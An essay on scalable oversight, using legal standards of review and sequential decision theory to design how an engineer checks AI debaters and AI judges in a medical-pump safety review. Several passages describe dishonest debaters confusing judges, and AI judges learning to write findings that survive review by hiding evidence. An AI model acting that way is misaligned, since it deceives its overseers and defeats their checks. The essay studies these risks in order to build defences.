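Rule 10(d) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure lets the parties to an appeal replace the ordinary record with a statement they both sign. The statement explains how the issues arose and how the trial court decided them, and includes only the facts essential to the appeal. The trial court approves the statement if it is truthful, and may add to it. Both parties and the trial court can check the statement, but the appeal judges have little to check it against.

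AI debaters would rarely agree so completely, because each gains from the other's loss. A debater might even dispute every sentence to make the engineer read everything. A modified procedure could give each side a limited number of challenges:

1. A neutral model writes a summary of 40 sentences and links each one to the passages that support it.
2. Each debater may contest five sentences. It must supply a replacement and link to a passage that justifies the change.
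3. A debater can use a challenge to add a sentence about something the summary left out.
4. The opponent accepts or rejects each change. Accepted changes go into the text.
5. The engineer reads the summary and settles the remaining disputes by opening the linked passages.

This combination is a proposal, and the numbers are illustrative. At 20 words a sentence, the summary is 800 words long. If all ten challenges remain in dispute, the replacements add 200 words, and two 150-word passages for each challenge add 3,000. The total is 4,000 words, which takes 16 minutes to read, compared with nearly 17 hours for the full record.

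A limit of five challenges would hurt the honest side if the summary contained a dozen serious errors. The engineer could instead count only unsuccessful challenges against the limit. A bad summary would then take longer to settle, but a debater could not waste much of her time with baseless objections. She would also have to reject corrections that are true but irrelevant, or a dishonest debater could make unlimited challenges over trivial wording.

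Debaters must be able to add sentences to the summary, because the worst error may be an omission. In the four-layer example, the decisive detail survives 66% of the time. If a debater restores it in 80% of the remaining cases, the engineer sees it about 93% of the time. But the debaters have to check the summary against the full record, since a detail missing from the first layer is missing from every layer above it.

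Links work best for narrow claims. The engineer can check "the timer does not work below 5°C" by opening one page of the manual, but "the tests were generally reassuring" might link to all 100 results, which makes the link almost useless. The rules could require the neutral model to replace such judgements with counts, such as "97 of 100 tests passed", and let the engineer check a random sample of the results if a count is disputed.

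Existing results support parts of this design. Judges in debates have used links to certified quotations, and Lee and colleagues' agent checked disputed points against the source, though without opposing parties. To test the whole procedure, researchers could take debates short enough to read in full and give different judges the transcript, an ordinary summary or a contested summary. Comparing the judges' accuracy would show whether challenges restore any accuracy lost through summarising. Researchers could also give the dishonest debater a stronger model than the honest one in some debates, to see whether the right to contest sentences mainly helps the more skilful side.

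## Standards of review: when to defer to an earlier judge

A neutral reader of the whole record can rule on the disputed points as well as summarise them. In the pump dispute, an AI judge could read all 250,000 words, decide every point and write ten pages of findings for the engineer to review. She then needs to know how far to trust those findings. Her review adds nothing if she accepts them all, but working through every point again would take the 17 hours that the AI judge was supposed to save.

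When appeal courts review a trial, they must decide how much to defer to the earlier decision. They follow rules called standards of review, which set the level of deference for each kind of question.

### Four standards

| Standard | What it governs | When the appeal court reverses |
|---|---|---|
| De novo | What the law means | Whenever it reaches a different answer |
| Clear error | A trial judge's findings of fact | When all the evidence leaves it with a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake |
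| Abuse of discretion | Choices that the law leaves to the trial judge, such as a sentence | When the judge applied the wrong law, ignored an important factor or relied on an improper one |
| Substantial evidence | A government agency's findings of fact | When the record as a whole could not satisfy a reasonable person |

De novo review gives the earlier decision no weight. In *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991), an appeals court had deferred to a trial judge's view of state law. The Supreme Court held that on questions of law "no form of appellate deference is acceptable" (quoted in Huang 2011, *Lightened Scrutiny*).

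The leading case on clear error is *Anderson v City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). A woman sued a city that had given a man the job she wanted, and the trial judge found that the city had discriminated against her. The appeal court went through the record and disagreed. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding. It held that if a trial judge's account is plausible in light of the whole record, an appeal court can't reverse it merely because it would have weighed the evidence differently.

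*Koon v. United States* (1996) is a leading case on the abuse-of-discretion standard. A judge had given two police officers shorter sentences than the federal guidelines recommended. The Supreme Court accepted some of his reasons but ruled that he should not have counted the loss of their careers. Steinman (2024) explains in *Law, Fact, and Appellate Review* that the standard does not protect mistakes of law, because a judge who gets the law wrong has by definition abused his discretion.

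The leading case on substantial evidence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Camera Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1951). An examiner heard witnesses on whether a company had fired an employee for testifying at a Board hearing, and recommended dismissing the case. The Board overruled its examiner and ordered the company to rehire the employee. The appeal court upheld the Board, believing it could not consider the examiner's disagreement.

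Critics had complained that the existing rule let courts "read only one side of the case" and stop once they found some evidence for the agency. The Supreme Court held that Congress had ruled this out, and that judges must also consider evidence in the record that weakens the agency's finding. It told the appeal court to give the examiner's report the weight it deserved, since the examiner had seen the witnesses and the Board had not.

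The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how courts review federal agencies, lets a court read only the parts of the record that either side cites. Under the same rule, an engineer reviewing an AI judge's finding would read the passages that the debaters cite against it as well as those that the AI judge cites for it.

### Harmless errors and late arguments

An appeal court normally leaves a decision in place if the error it finds did not affect the result, which lawyers call a harmless error. If the AI judge's findings give the wrong date for a cold-weather test, the engineer should correct the date and keep the verdict. The same rule would help against a debater who tries to win by pointing to one careless phrase.

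A party also usually loses any point that it did not raise at the right time. Steinman describes three Supreme Court cases on this. In *Unitherm* (2006), a company argued that the evidence against it was too weak before the jury gave its verdict, but did not renew the argument afterwards, so the court held that it had lost the right to raise it on appeal. In *Ortiz v. Jordan* (2011), the court barred an appeal against a ruling made before trial, because the evidence at trial had replaced the papers that ruling was based on. In *Dupree v. Younger* (2023), the court made an exception for purely legal points, which new evidence can't change.

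Without such a rule, a debater could save its best argument for the engineer's short review, when the opponent has little time to answer. But strict forfeiture suits lawsuits better than safety checks, because the patients who depend on the pump had no say in what the debaters argued. A protocol could deny a debater any reward for a point it raises late and still let the engineer send that point back to the AI judge.

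### Why courts defer, and on which questions

Trial judges see the witnesses, which helps them decide whom to believe. *Anderson v City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* gives two further reasons to defer. Practice makes trial judges expert at finding facts, and repeating their work would probably add very little accuracy while taking up a huge amount of judges' time. Steinman adds that the trial judge follows the whole proceeding, while an appeal judge may read only the parts of the transcript that the parties point out.

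Questions of law are different because two trial judges may read the same statute in opposite ways, and people need one answer. An appeal court's answer also guides later cases, which justifies spending more time on it.

This division depends on separating law from fact, a distinction judges have called "vexing", "elusive" and "slippery". What a driver did is a question of fact, and what "negligent" means is a question of law. Whether the driver was negligent is a mixed question of law and fact. The Supreme Court chooses the standard of review for a mixed question by asking whether answering it is mainly legal or mainly factual work.

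Steinman thinks this test fails, and uses *Google v. Oracle* (2021) to show why. A jury had found that Google's copying of Oracle's computer code was "fair use", which copyright law permits. The Supreme Court said it would review that conclusion de novo, but it deferred to the jury on whether Google had copied only what it needed. Steinman argues that this supposedly factual finding already contains most of the judgement about fairness, so the Court did not really review the conclusion de novo.

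He proposes asking what the appeal court intends to do with the question. The court should be free to set any general rule that would apply to other cases. When it has no further general guidance to offer, it should defer to the earlier result unless it can identify a specific fault in the reasoning or procedure. The engineer could use this test without deciding what counts as law. If her correction would apply to other pumps, she should decide the point herself and add her answer to the AI judge's instructions.

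### Do the standards change results?

Judges and scholars disagree about how much the standards matter. In *Law, Fact, and Discretion in the Federal Courts*, Anderson (2012) cites an appeal judge who called the standard of review "everything", and notes that academics have long doubted whether it constrains judges at all.

Appeals judges reverse less often under deferential standards of review. In 2008, federal appeals judges voted to reverse in 25.5% of cases under de novo review, 15.1% under abuse of discretion and 12.0% under clear error. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *How Important Are Standards of Review* found that de novo appeals in that circuit were nearly 20% more likely to end in reversal than appeals under deferential standards.

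But cases aren't assigned to standards at random, so the standards may not cause the difference in reversal rates. Trial judges may make more mistakes on questions of law, and lawyers who face a deferential standard may appeal only when their case is strong. Reversal rates also vary between circuits. In 2015, they ranged from 4.7% in the Tenth Circuit to 18.3% in the Seventh (Stanzione, 2016, *Federal Appeals Court Reversal Rates Show Disparities*), a spread about as wide as the one between standards. Judges also usually write an opinion after deciding the case, so they could pick a standard that fits the result.

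*Changing Standards of Review* (Dobbins, 2019) compares reversal rates in one court before and after a change in the standard, because the ideal test, having a court decide the same cases under two standards, is impossible. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog notes that studies of state courts in Texas and California often found that such changes had no effect.

A shortage of time can change how much courts defer even when the standard stays the same. Starting in 2002, a surge in immigration appeals raised the caseloads of the Second and Ninth Circuits by more than 40%. Huang found that three years into the surge, reversal rates in unrelated civil appeals had fallen by about four percentage points in each court, from roughly 10% in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth. Rates in the other circuits stayed fairly flat. Reversals in the Second Circuit had also dropped in the late 1990s, when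 five of its 13 seats were vacant, and they rebounded once new judges arrived.

Justice Powell worried in his separate opinion in the Bessemer City case that overburdened courts would simply recite the clear-error rule when a case needed a thorough review. An engineer with too many findings to review could likewise defer to the AI judge without a thorough review, and the hospital might take the falling number of reversals as a sign that the AI judge had improved.

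### What the engineer should decide afresh

Suppose the hospital requires pumps to be "safe in ordinary use". The courts' standards suggest this division of work:

| Question | How the engineer should treat the AI judge's answer |
|---|---|
| Does "ordinary use" include unheated ambulances? | Decide afresh, because this is what the rule means |
| How many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one overdose? | Decide afresh, because this depends on the hospital's values |
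| Does the log show a two-second gap in the sensor readings? | Accept it unless it is clearly wrong |
| Would the backup timer have stopped the pump in time? | Accept it if the evidence still looks adequate after reading both sides' citations |
| Should the debaters have had another round? | Accept it unless the AI judge ignored something important |

Judges have time to decide questions about rules and values afresh because each answer can be reused. If 1,000 verdicts depend on whether ordinary use includes ambulances, spending ten hours on that question works out to 36 seconds per verdict. But a mistaken answer would also be reused in all 1,000 verdicts.

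Following a rule accurately may not be enough to judge well. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model cases that human judges had already decided under nearly identical conditions. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges did, and its decisions closely resembled those of students. Whether this makes it a better judge depends on whether judges should sometimes depart from the letter of the law. That is a question about values, and more capable models would not settle it.

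The courts' reasons for deferring on facts apply only partly to AI. The engineer can read the same text that the AI judge read, so, unlike an appeal court, she doesn't miss a witness's tone of voice. Her main reason to defer is that she can't read everything. For the simplest facts, she may not need an AI judge. *The Stability Trap* (2026) recommends using an exact text search to check whether an output contains a particular phrase, and keeping AI judges for things like tone or reading comprehension. Similarly, a program could find every gap in the pump's log.

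### When to overrule the first judge

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. The AI judge has read everything and is right 85% of the time. The engineer has read much less and is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Engineer right | Engineer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge right | 63.75% | 21.25% |
| AI judge wrong | 11.25% | 3.75% |

The engineer and the AI judge disagree in 32.5% of cases, and the AI judge is right in about 65% of those (21.25 ÷ 32.5). If the engineer reversed every verdict she disagreed with, accuracy would fall from 85% to 75%.

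She shouldn't always give way, though, because some of her readings are more conclusive than others. Let *c* be the probability that she is right, judged from her own reading alone. When she disagrees with the AI judge, the odds that she is right are

*c*/(1 − *c*) × 0.15/0.85.

These odds are better than even only if *c* is above 0.85. If she is 75% sure from her own reading, she has a 35% chance of being right. At 90% her chance is 61%, and at 95% it is 77%. (This treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful.)

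Review therefore helps only if her confidence varies from case to case. Suppose she finds a decisive passage in half the cases and is right 95% of the time in those. In the other half she is right 55% of the time, so her average is still 75%. If she reverses only when she has found a decisive passage, accuracy is 95% in those cases and stays at 85% in the rest, or 90% overall. She reverses about 9% of verdicts, and 77% of her reversals are correct.

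That gain depends on her knowing how reliable she is. In the debates about hidden stories, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. If the engineer is also right only 88% of the time when she is that confident, overall accuracy is 86.5%, and her review adds 1.5 percentage points instead of five.

The threshold also changes with the question, because it equals the AI judge's own accuracy. If the AI judge reads logs correctly 98% of the time, the engineer should be more than 98% sure before overruling it. If it is right only 60% of the time about what the hospital values, the engineer needs to be only more than 60% sure. De novo review, which gives the earlier verdict no weight, corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

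### Errors that both judges share

The calculation assumes that the two judges make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that some feature of the case fools both of them 10% of the time, while their overall accuracy stays the same:

| | Independent errors | Both fooled in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| How often they agree | 67.5% | 81.7% |
| Verdict is right when they agree | 94.4% | 86.7% |
| AI judge is right when they disagree | 65.4% | 77.3% |

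The judges agree more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. A hospital that counted only agreements would think its system had improved.

A second AI judge based on a different model might reduce shared errors. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), an audit of papers by AI research agents, cites evidence that a reviewer based on a different model can catch errors that one based on the same model misses, but that the reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. Because most research on AI judges has used short outputs, the audit used a second judge to regrade a sample of long submissions, partly to test whether verdicts depend on which company supplied the judge when that company also built some of the agents.

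### A first judge that the debaters have swayed

An AI judge's average accuracy can hide a weakness that debaters have learned to exploit. Suppose a dishonest debater has found a style of argument that cuts the AI judge's accuracy to 40%. If the engineer continues to reverse only when she has found a decisive passage, overall accuracy in those cases is 67.5%, compared with 75% if she ignored the AI judge completely. Reading its findings first could make things worse, because they may repeat the debater's framing in a neutral tone.

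Courts accept some risk that a judge's findings repeat one side's argument. Trial judges sometimes ask the winning side to draft the findings, and under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, an appeals court must defer to those findings even if the judge copied the draft word for word. There is less reason to defer this much in AI oversight, because software can mark every passage in the findings that closely matches a debater's text, and the engineer can treat those passages as one side's argument.

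### Findings written to survive review

A first judge may also adapt to how closely the reviewer will check the decision. In *Law, Fact, and the Threat of Reversal From Above*, Smith (2014) argues that judges are freer to follow their own policy preferences in cases that turn on facts, because higher courts are less likely to review them. Similarly, in federal sentencing, Democratic appointees gave more lenient sentences than Republican appointees, and the gap widened when appeal courts reviewed departures from the sentencing guidelines more deferentially.

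If developers rewarded an AI judge whenever the engineer upheld its verdict, it could learn to present a value judgement as a finding of fact, or to leave out the evidence that would make the engineer hesitate. Flaws in well-written findings can be hard to spot. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes how AI models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. One of the human judges marking the answers remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another AI model also marked the answers, and its grades differed substantially from the human ones.

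Asking the AI judge to repeat its work does not solve this problem. *The Stability Trap* found that AI judges could give highly consistent verdicts while their reasoning was unstable. In the worst case, a judge consistently approves a faulty output based on invented calculations. If consistent approvals skip human review, nobody checks the calculations.

### Rereading some cases in full

One remedy is to pick cases at random and have a person reread them completely. The AI judge and the debaters can't prepare for this, because they don't know which cases the person will pick. At 16 hours and 40 minutes a case, the cost rises quickly. The table assumes that a debater's trick has made 5% of a large number of verdicts wrong, and that a full rereading always reveals the mistake:

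| Cases reread | Hours | Chance of missing the trick entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 333 | 36% |
| 60 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 100 | 1,667 | 0.6% |

Twenty rereadings also give only a rough measure of the AI judge's accuracy. If they turn up three mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The person who rereads will make mistakes too, so the rate of disagreement can overstate the AI judge's error rate. If the AI judge is wrong 15% of the time and the person is wrong 10% of the time, with independent errors, they would disagree on 22% of the verdicts.

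Rare audits are a weak deterrent unless the penalty is severe. Suppose a misleading finding earns the AI judge one point if nobody catches it, the hospital audits 2% of verdicts, and an audit exposes the problem 90% of the time. To deter misleading findings, the penalty must exceed about 55 points. By comparison, when an opponent exposes a false sentence 80% of the time, the penalty only has to exceed a quarter of a point. A 55-point penalty would also punish honest mistakes, and the AI judge might learn to write findings too vague to be wrong. The hospital would do better to let the debaters challenge findings routinely, and use random rereadings to measure what those challenges miss.

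The rereadings have to include verdicts that nobody challenged. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) graded models' answers to questions about Indian financial regulation. An earlier audit had rechecked only the answers that failed a strict scoring rule, so it could find good answers the rule had rejected but not bad ones the rule had accepted. A second AI judge then checked every answer, which made it possible to estimate both kinds of error. People settled the cases where the AI judges disagreed, and neither AI judge was right often enough in those cases to serve as an answer key.

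None of these experiments tested the whole arrangement, in which an AI judge decides a debate and a person reviews its findings under different standards. The case for it rests on the courts' experience and on arithmetic with assumed accuracy rates. Random rereadings could replace those assumptions with measurements for each kind of question, but 20 rereadings spread evenly over the five kinds in the pump example would give only four of each.

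## When to stop reading, and how to decide in doubt

Whichever shortcut the engineer uses, she can nearly always read a little more before she decides, by opening another cited page or asking for another round. More reading is worthwhile only if it could change her verdict and the expected improvement is worth more than the time it takes.

### What another chapter is worth

Suppose wrongly approving an unsafe pump costs 20 units of harm and wrongly rejecting a safe one costs 1. If *p* is the probability that the pump is safe, approving it has an expected cost of 20(1 − *p*) and rejecting it has an expected cost of *p*. Approval is cheaper when

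20(1 − *p*) < *p*, or *p* > 20/21,

which is about 95.2%. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. At 4 to 1 the threshold is 80%, and at 100 to 1 it is 99%. The engineer may therefore think that a pump is probably safe and still be right to reject it.

Now suppose she is 90% sure the pump is safe. Her expected loss is 2 if she approves and 0.9 if she rejects, so if she stops reading she should reject. A chapter she has not read would reveal a flaw 80% of the time if one exists, and would never suggest a flaw that isn't there. If she reads it and finds nothing, her confidence rises to 97.8% and she approves. Overall, this plan gives her a 2% chance of approving an unsafe pump, so her expected loss is 0.4. The chapter is worth reading if she values the time it takes at less than the 0.5 reduction in expected loss.

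If the chapter would reveal only half of all flaws, finding none would raise her confidence to 94.7%, just below the threshold. She would reject the pump whatever she found, so reading this chapter alone would not help. But two such chapters would together reveal 75% of flaws, assuming each misses flaws independently. If neither showed a problem, she would be 97.3% sure, and reading both would cut her expected loss to 0.5. So when she decides whether to keep reading, she has to consider more than just the next chapter.

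QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* gives the full solution, which takes all possible later readings into account. The reader continues while her confidence is between a lower and an upper cutoff, and decides once it leaves that range. The range narrows as the loss from reading each piece grows, so she decides sooner and makes more mistakes. If the two kinds of mistake carry losses of 20 and 1, she shouldn't read at all when reading the next piece adds a loss of 20/21 or more, because even certainty could not reduce her expected loss by more than that.

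### Wald's test and who picks the evidence

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a test of this kind during the Second World War. For each new piece of evidence, the reader estimates how many times more likely it would be if the pump were safe than if it were unsafe. She multiplies these ratios together and stops when the product is high enough to approve or low enough to reject. To keep each kind of error to about 5%, she approves at 0.95/0.05 = 19 or above and rejects at 1/19 or below. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low or lower needs fewer observations on average.

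Suppose a safe pump passes 90% of its tests and an unsafe one passes 60%. Each pass the engineer draws at random multiplies the ratio by 1.5, and each failure divides it by four. Eight passes in a row bring it to about 26, so she stops and approves. But if the pump's defender picks the tests from a file of 100, the file will contain about 60 passes even if the pump is unsafe. The defender could show her eight passes whether or not the pump is safe, so she learns almost nothing from them. She should draw the tests at random or let the attacker choose them.

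A party that has to reveal every result can still gain by choosing when to stop. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that researches its own product and wants approval whether or not the product is good. The company stops as soon as the regulator is just willing to approve. Suppose a pump is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, research is free, and the regulator approves only if the probability that the pump is safe is at least 20/21, because approving an unsafe pump is 20 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. Every safe pump eventually wins approval, and so do 5% of the unsafe ones. The regulator's average loss is 0.5 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.5, the same as if it had rejected every pump without seeing any research.

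This problem remains even if a statistical test limits errors no matter when the applicant stops. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) describes approval tests of this kind. With a limit of 5%, at most one unsafe pump in 20 would ever reach the approval level, but the company in the example already stays within that limit.

Henry and Ottaviani's regulator does better by committing to a standard in advance. If research is free, a stricter standard than the regulator would insist on case by case can eliminate both kinds of error. If research is expensive, a very strict standard makes companies give up on good products, so the regulator should commit to a more lenient one than it would insist on case by case. AI debaters can produce arguments at little expense, which favours a strict standard, although the engineer still has to spend time reading them.

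Wald's test also assumes that observations are independent, but debaters respond to earlier rounds. In simulations reported in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026), error rates rose from under 2% to about 7%, against a target of 5%, when successive scores were strongly correlated. Morandi also used the test to stop discussions among three cooperating models, with another model scoring how far they agreed. On school mathematics problems, it nearly always stopped after one round. It used about a quarter as many model calls as five rounds did, and accuracy was 97.0% rather than 99.0%. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, it ran to the eight-round limit 99.5% of the time, because the scores were about the same for correct and incorrect agreement. A short trial on questions with known answers can reveal whether the scores have this problem before anyone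 relies on the test.

### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

The 95% threshold is meaningful only if the engineer's confidence is calibrated, so that she is right about 95% of the time when she says she is 95% sure. Judges in debate experiments have been much less reliable. Carro and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after reading a debate. Of all the judgments pooled for this analysis, 61.3% were correct. Of the roughly one quarter rated 85 or higher, 75.0% were correct.

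The ratings therefore contained some information, but approving at that level would be a costly mistake. If a pump has a 75% chance of being safe, approving it costs 5 on average and rejecting it costs 0.75. Even the overconfident judges of debates about hidden stories, who were right 88% of the time when at least 95% sure, would have done better to reject. (Carro and colleagues' scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so a rating of 85 was not a claim to be right 85% of the time.)

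Being persuaded also isn't evidence of being right. In the same study, hearing a single consultant made people more confident but no more accurate.

The hospital could measure how often the engineer is right at each level of confidence and use those figures in place of her own estimates. This takes many test cases, since the hospital would need to see about 59 correct approvals in a row to be reasonably sure that her approvals are at least 95% accurate. The test cases also have to resemble the real ones, because debaters that have learned to exploit her errors could make her less accurate without making her less confident.

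### Who wins when the judge is confused

Sometimes the engineer runs out of reading time before she can tell which debater is right. The hospital needs a rule for such cases, and the debaters will adapt to whichever rule it picks.

Suppose that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and that a dishonest debater wins 20% of the debates the engineer understands. The table shows how much its average reward changes if it confuses her instead. In the last row, it wins 30% of the extra rounds.

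| Rule when the engineer is undecided | Dishonest attacker, safe pump | Dishonest defender, unsafe pump |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the pump | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Approve the pump | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Toss a coin | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Abstain and reward neither side | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Hold another round on the open point | +0.1 | +0.1 |

**A burden of proof** decides which side loses when the judge is in doubt, usually the side that wants action. American drug regulation moved toward such a rule over the twentieth century, as Henry and Ottaviani recount. At first, companies could sell a drug when they chose, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it. After a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data before marketing a drug.

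Rejecting when in doubt limits the harm but gives attackers a strong reason to cause doubt. Suppose 90% of pumps are safe and attackers manage to confuse the engineer half the time. If she rejects the pumps she is confused about, the average loss is 0.45 per pump reviewed, compared with 1.0 if she approves them. If attackers learn to confuse her every time, the loss is 0.9 with rejection and 2.0 with approval. Rejection is still the better default, but the hospital could get the same result by banning all new pumps, without paying for debates. In training, defenders would get no reward for clear and honest work, so they would have no reason to produce it.

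**A default verdict** can be whatever the engineer would choose without a debate, which is not necessarily rejection. That choice depends on how many pumps are safe. If 98% are, the average loss per pump is 0.4 from approving them all and 0.98 from rejecting them all. Approving in doubt would then lead to a smaller loss on average, but it would reward defenders of unsafe pumps for causing confusion.

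If doubt leads to rejection, a confusing attack suggests that the pump has no real flaw, because an attacker who had found one could simply point to it. But if the engineer starts approving pumps for this reason, their defenders also gain by being confusing. An honest attacker facing an obfuscated argument may also know there is a flaw but be unable to point to it.

**Abstention** sends the case to someone who can read all of it. This removes the reward for confusing the judge only if neither side gains from an abstention. In a zero-sum game, a draw is worth as much to each side as a coin toss, so a debater who expects to lose will still prefer a draw. Denying both sides any reward fixes this, but it also punishes an honest debater for its opponent's behaviour.

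The engineer should abstain when a full review has a lower expected loss than either verdict. If the review always finds the right answer and carries a loss of 0.3, she should abstain whenever she is between 30% and 98.5% sure that the pump is safe. With a loss of 0.9, the range shrinks to between 90% and 95.5%. Each full reading of the pump record takes nearly 17 hours, so debaters who could force abstentions at will would soon use up the reviewers' time.

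Another round is useful if the engineer can name the open point and say which answer would change her verdict. She might ask only whether the backup timer worked at 2°C, allow each side 200 words and a quotation, and refuse any further extension. If she allowed more extensions, the side that expects to lose would always ask for one.

### What extra rounds do to the verdict

More debate can make a judge trust a document more, even when the document is wrong. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models 600 factual questions, each with a passage containing the answer. They had altered the answer in half of the passages, for example by changing the year of a census from 2006 to 1966. One debater defended the passage's answer, and the other defended the answer the model had given from memory. A third copy of the model read the passage and the debate and picked a winner.

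| Judge | Rounds | Correct passage | Smallest alterations | Largest alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 61.7% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| | 3 | 98.7% | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| | 5 | 99.3% | 3.3% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 70.0% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| | 3 | 96.0% | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| | 5 | 96.0% | 33.3% | 55.0% |

With the smallest alterations, the number of final answers Claude got right fell from 28 out of 60 to 2. A perfect judge would have got only about half of these right, because the model's memory was correct on only half of them.

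With the extra rounds, Claude's accuracy across all 600 questions rose from 56.0% to 62.0%, because it stopped rejecting correct passages. But when one kind of mistake is 20 times as bad as the other, a rule that improves average accuracy can still do harm if it adds mistakes of the worse kind. The danger is greatest when the document is only slightly wrong, such as a pump manual that gives the temperature limit for an earlier model. Both judges are now old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

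Zhou and colleagues also tried a version in which the critic could not see the passage and the system could abstain. If the judge found the passage reasonable, the system used it. If not, the system used the model's remembered answer when the model was at least 90% confident in it, and otherwise abstained. With this version, Claude scored 47.9% on all the altered passages, compared with 24.7% after five ordinary rounds, and 91.0% on correct passages. A discussion among three copies of Claude, without a judge, did slightly better overall, scoring 72.7% compared with 69.8%.

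Other results give little guidance on when to stop. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) found no measurable gain in quality between turns four and eight on 20 topics. But the scores were already about 8.2 out of 10 at turn four, which left little room for improvement, and they did not measure which side was right. In *Meta-Moderator* (2026), a trained model chose when to stop a discussion and then gave the final answer. Accuracy on one set of questions was 72.0%, compared with 62.0% when the model only gave the answer after three fixed rounds, and at most 66.8% when it only chose when to stop. How well stopping works seems to depend partly on who decides afterwards.

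### Why more judges may not help

A hospital could also have several judges vote on the same debate. Carro and colleagues tested this in a study of 507 people across five experiments. Their figures for individual judges come from one experiment. Their voting results combine the judgments from that experiment with those of people who later discussed the debate in groups.

| Human judges | Before the debate | After the debate |
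|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Part of the difference between the rows comes from the people involved. In what appears to be the same combined data, individual judgments were right 61.3% of the time, so voting added about one percentage point and weighting votes by confidence added another three. If there were 72 groups, as the percentages suggest, the weighted vote got only two more right than the simple majority. Discussion added nothing to what group members had gained from the debate. They were right 63.0% of the time before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

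Weaker AI models did not gain reliably from debate, with or without a panel. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% as a single judge, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. For the panels, Carro and colleagues told some judges to start with a true general belief about the topic and others to start with a false one. Voting by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three.

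Discussion among identical models mostly made the minority give in. When three copies of a model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they didn't have to agree, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while those in a wrong minority switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for seven-judge panels drawn from a pool of five different models. The judges on these panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.

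Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula that explains why extra judges can add so little. If *K* judges each err with probability ε, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the share of judges who are wrong on a given case has a variance of

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*.

Suppose each judge is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, nearly every case in a large panel has about 20% wrong votes, so the majority is right. If their errors are perfectly correlated, all the judges are right in 80% of cases and all are wrong in the other 20%, so the panel is no better than one judge. In between, the panel has the same variance as *K*/[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] independent judges:

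| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.4, no panel can be worth more than 2.5 independent judges, however large it is.

Laddha and colleagues tested small models that compared answers with a reference solution. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-judge panels 89.61%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors were in a panel of nine larger models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If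 the judges' errors had been independent, the panel should have been right about 94% of the time.

Even unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time in Kohli's test, below the 95.2% the engineer needs for approval. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since Kohli chose to include sentences on which people were divided. But shared errors appear elsewhere too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten open models was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and finds that using different model families or instructions did not remove the shared errors.

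A debater in training would make the problem worse. It gains most from arguments that fool a majority of the panel at once, so it would search for errors the judges share.

### Dividing a long transcript among readers

Several judges can also finish sooner by reading different parts, though the total reading time stays the same. Ten readers could each take 25,000 words of the pump record and finish in 100 minutes, while one reader would need nearly 17 hours.

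A majority vote would be a mistake here, because one reader might be the only one to see the sensor gap, and the other nine would outvote her. One proven flaw should be enough to reject the pump. But if each reader has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will. Giving each part to two readers, and counting only flaws that both report, lowers this to about 2.5% if their errors are independent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.4, it is still about 20%. The second reader also doubles the total reading time, and a real flaw is missed if either reader overlooks it.

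Dividing the record among readers by page works badly when the answer depends on passages that are far apart. If two decisive passages are placed at random, the same reader gets both only about one time in ten. One reader would see the pump defender's concession on page 40, another its qualification on page 110, and a third the return to the original claim on page 250, so none of them would notice the contradiction.

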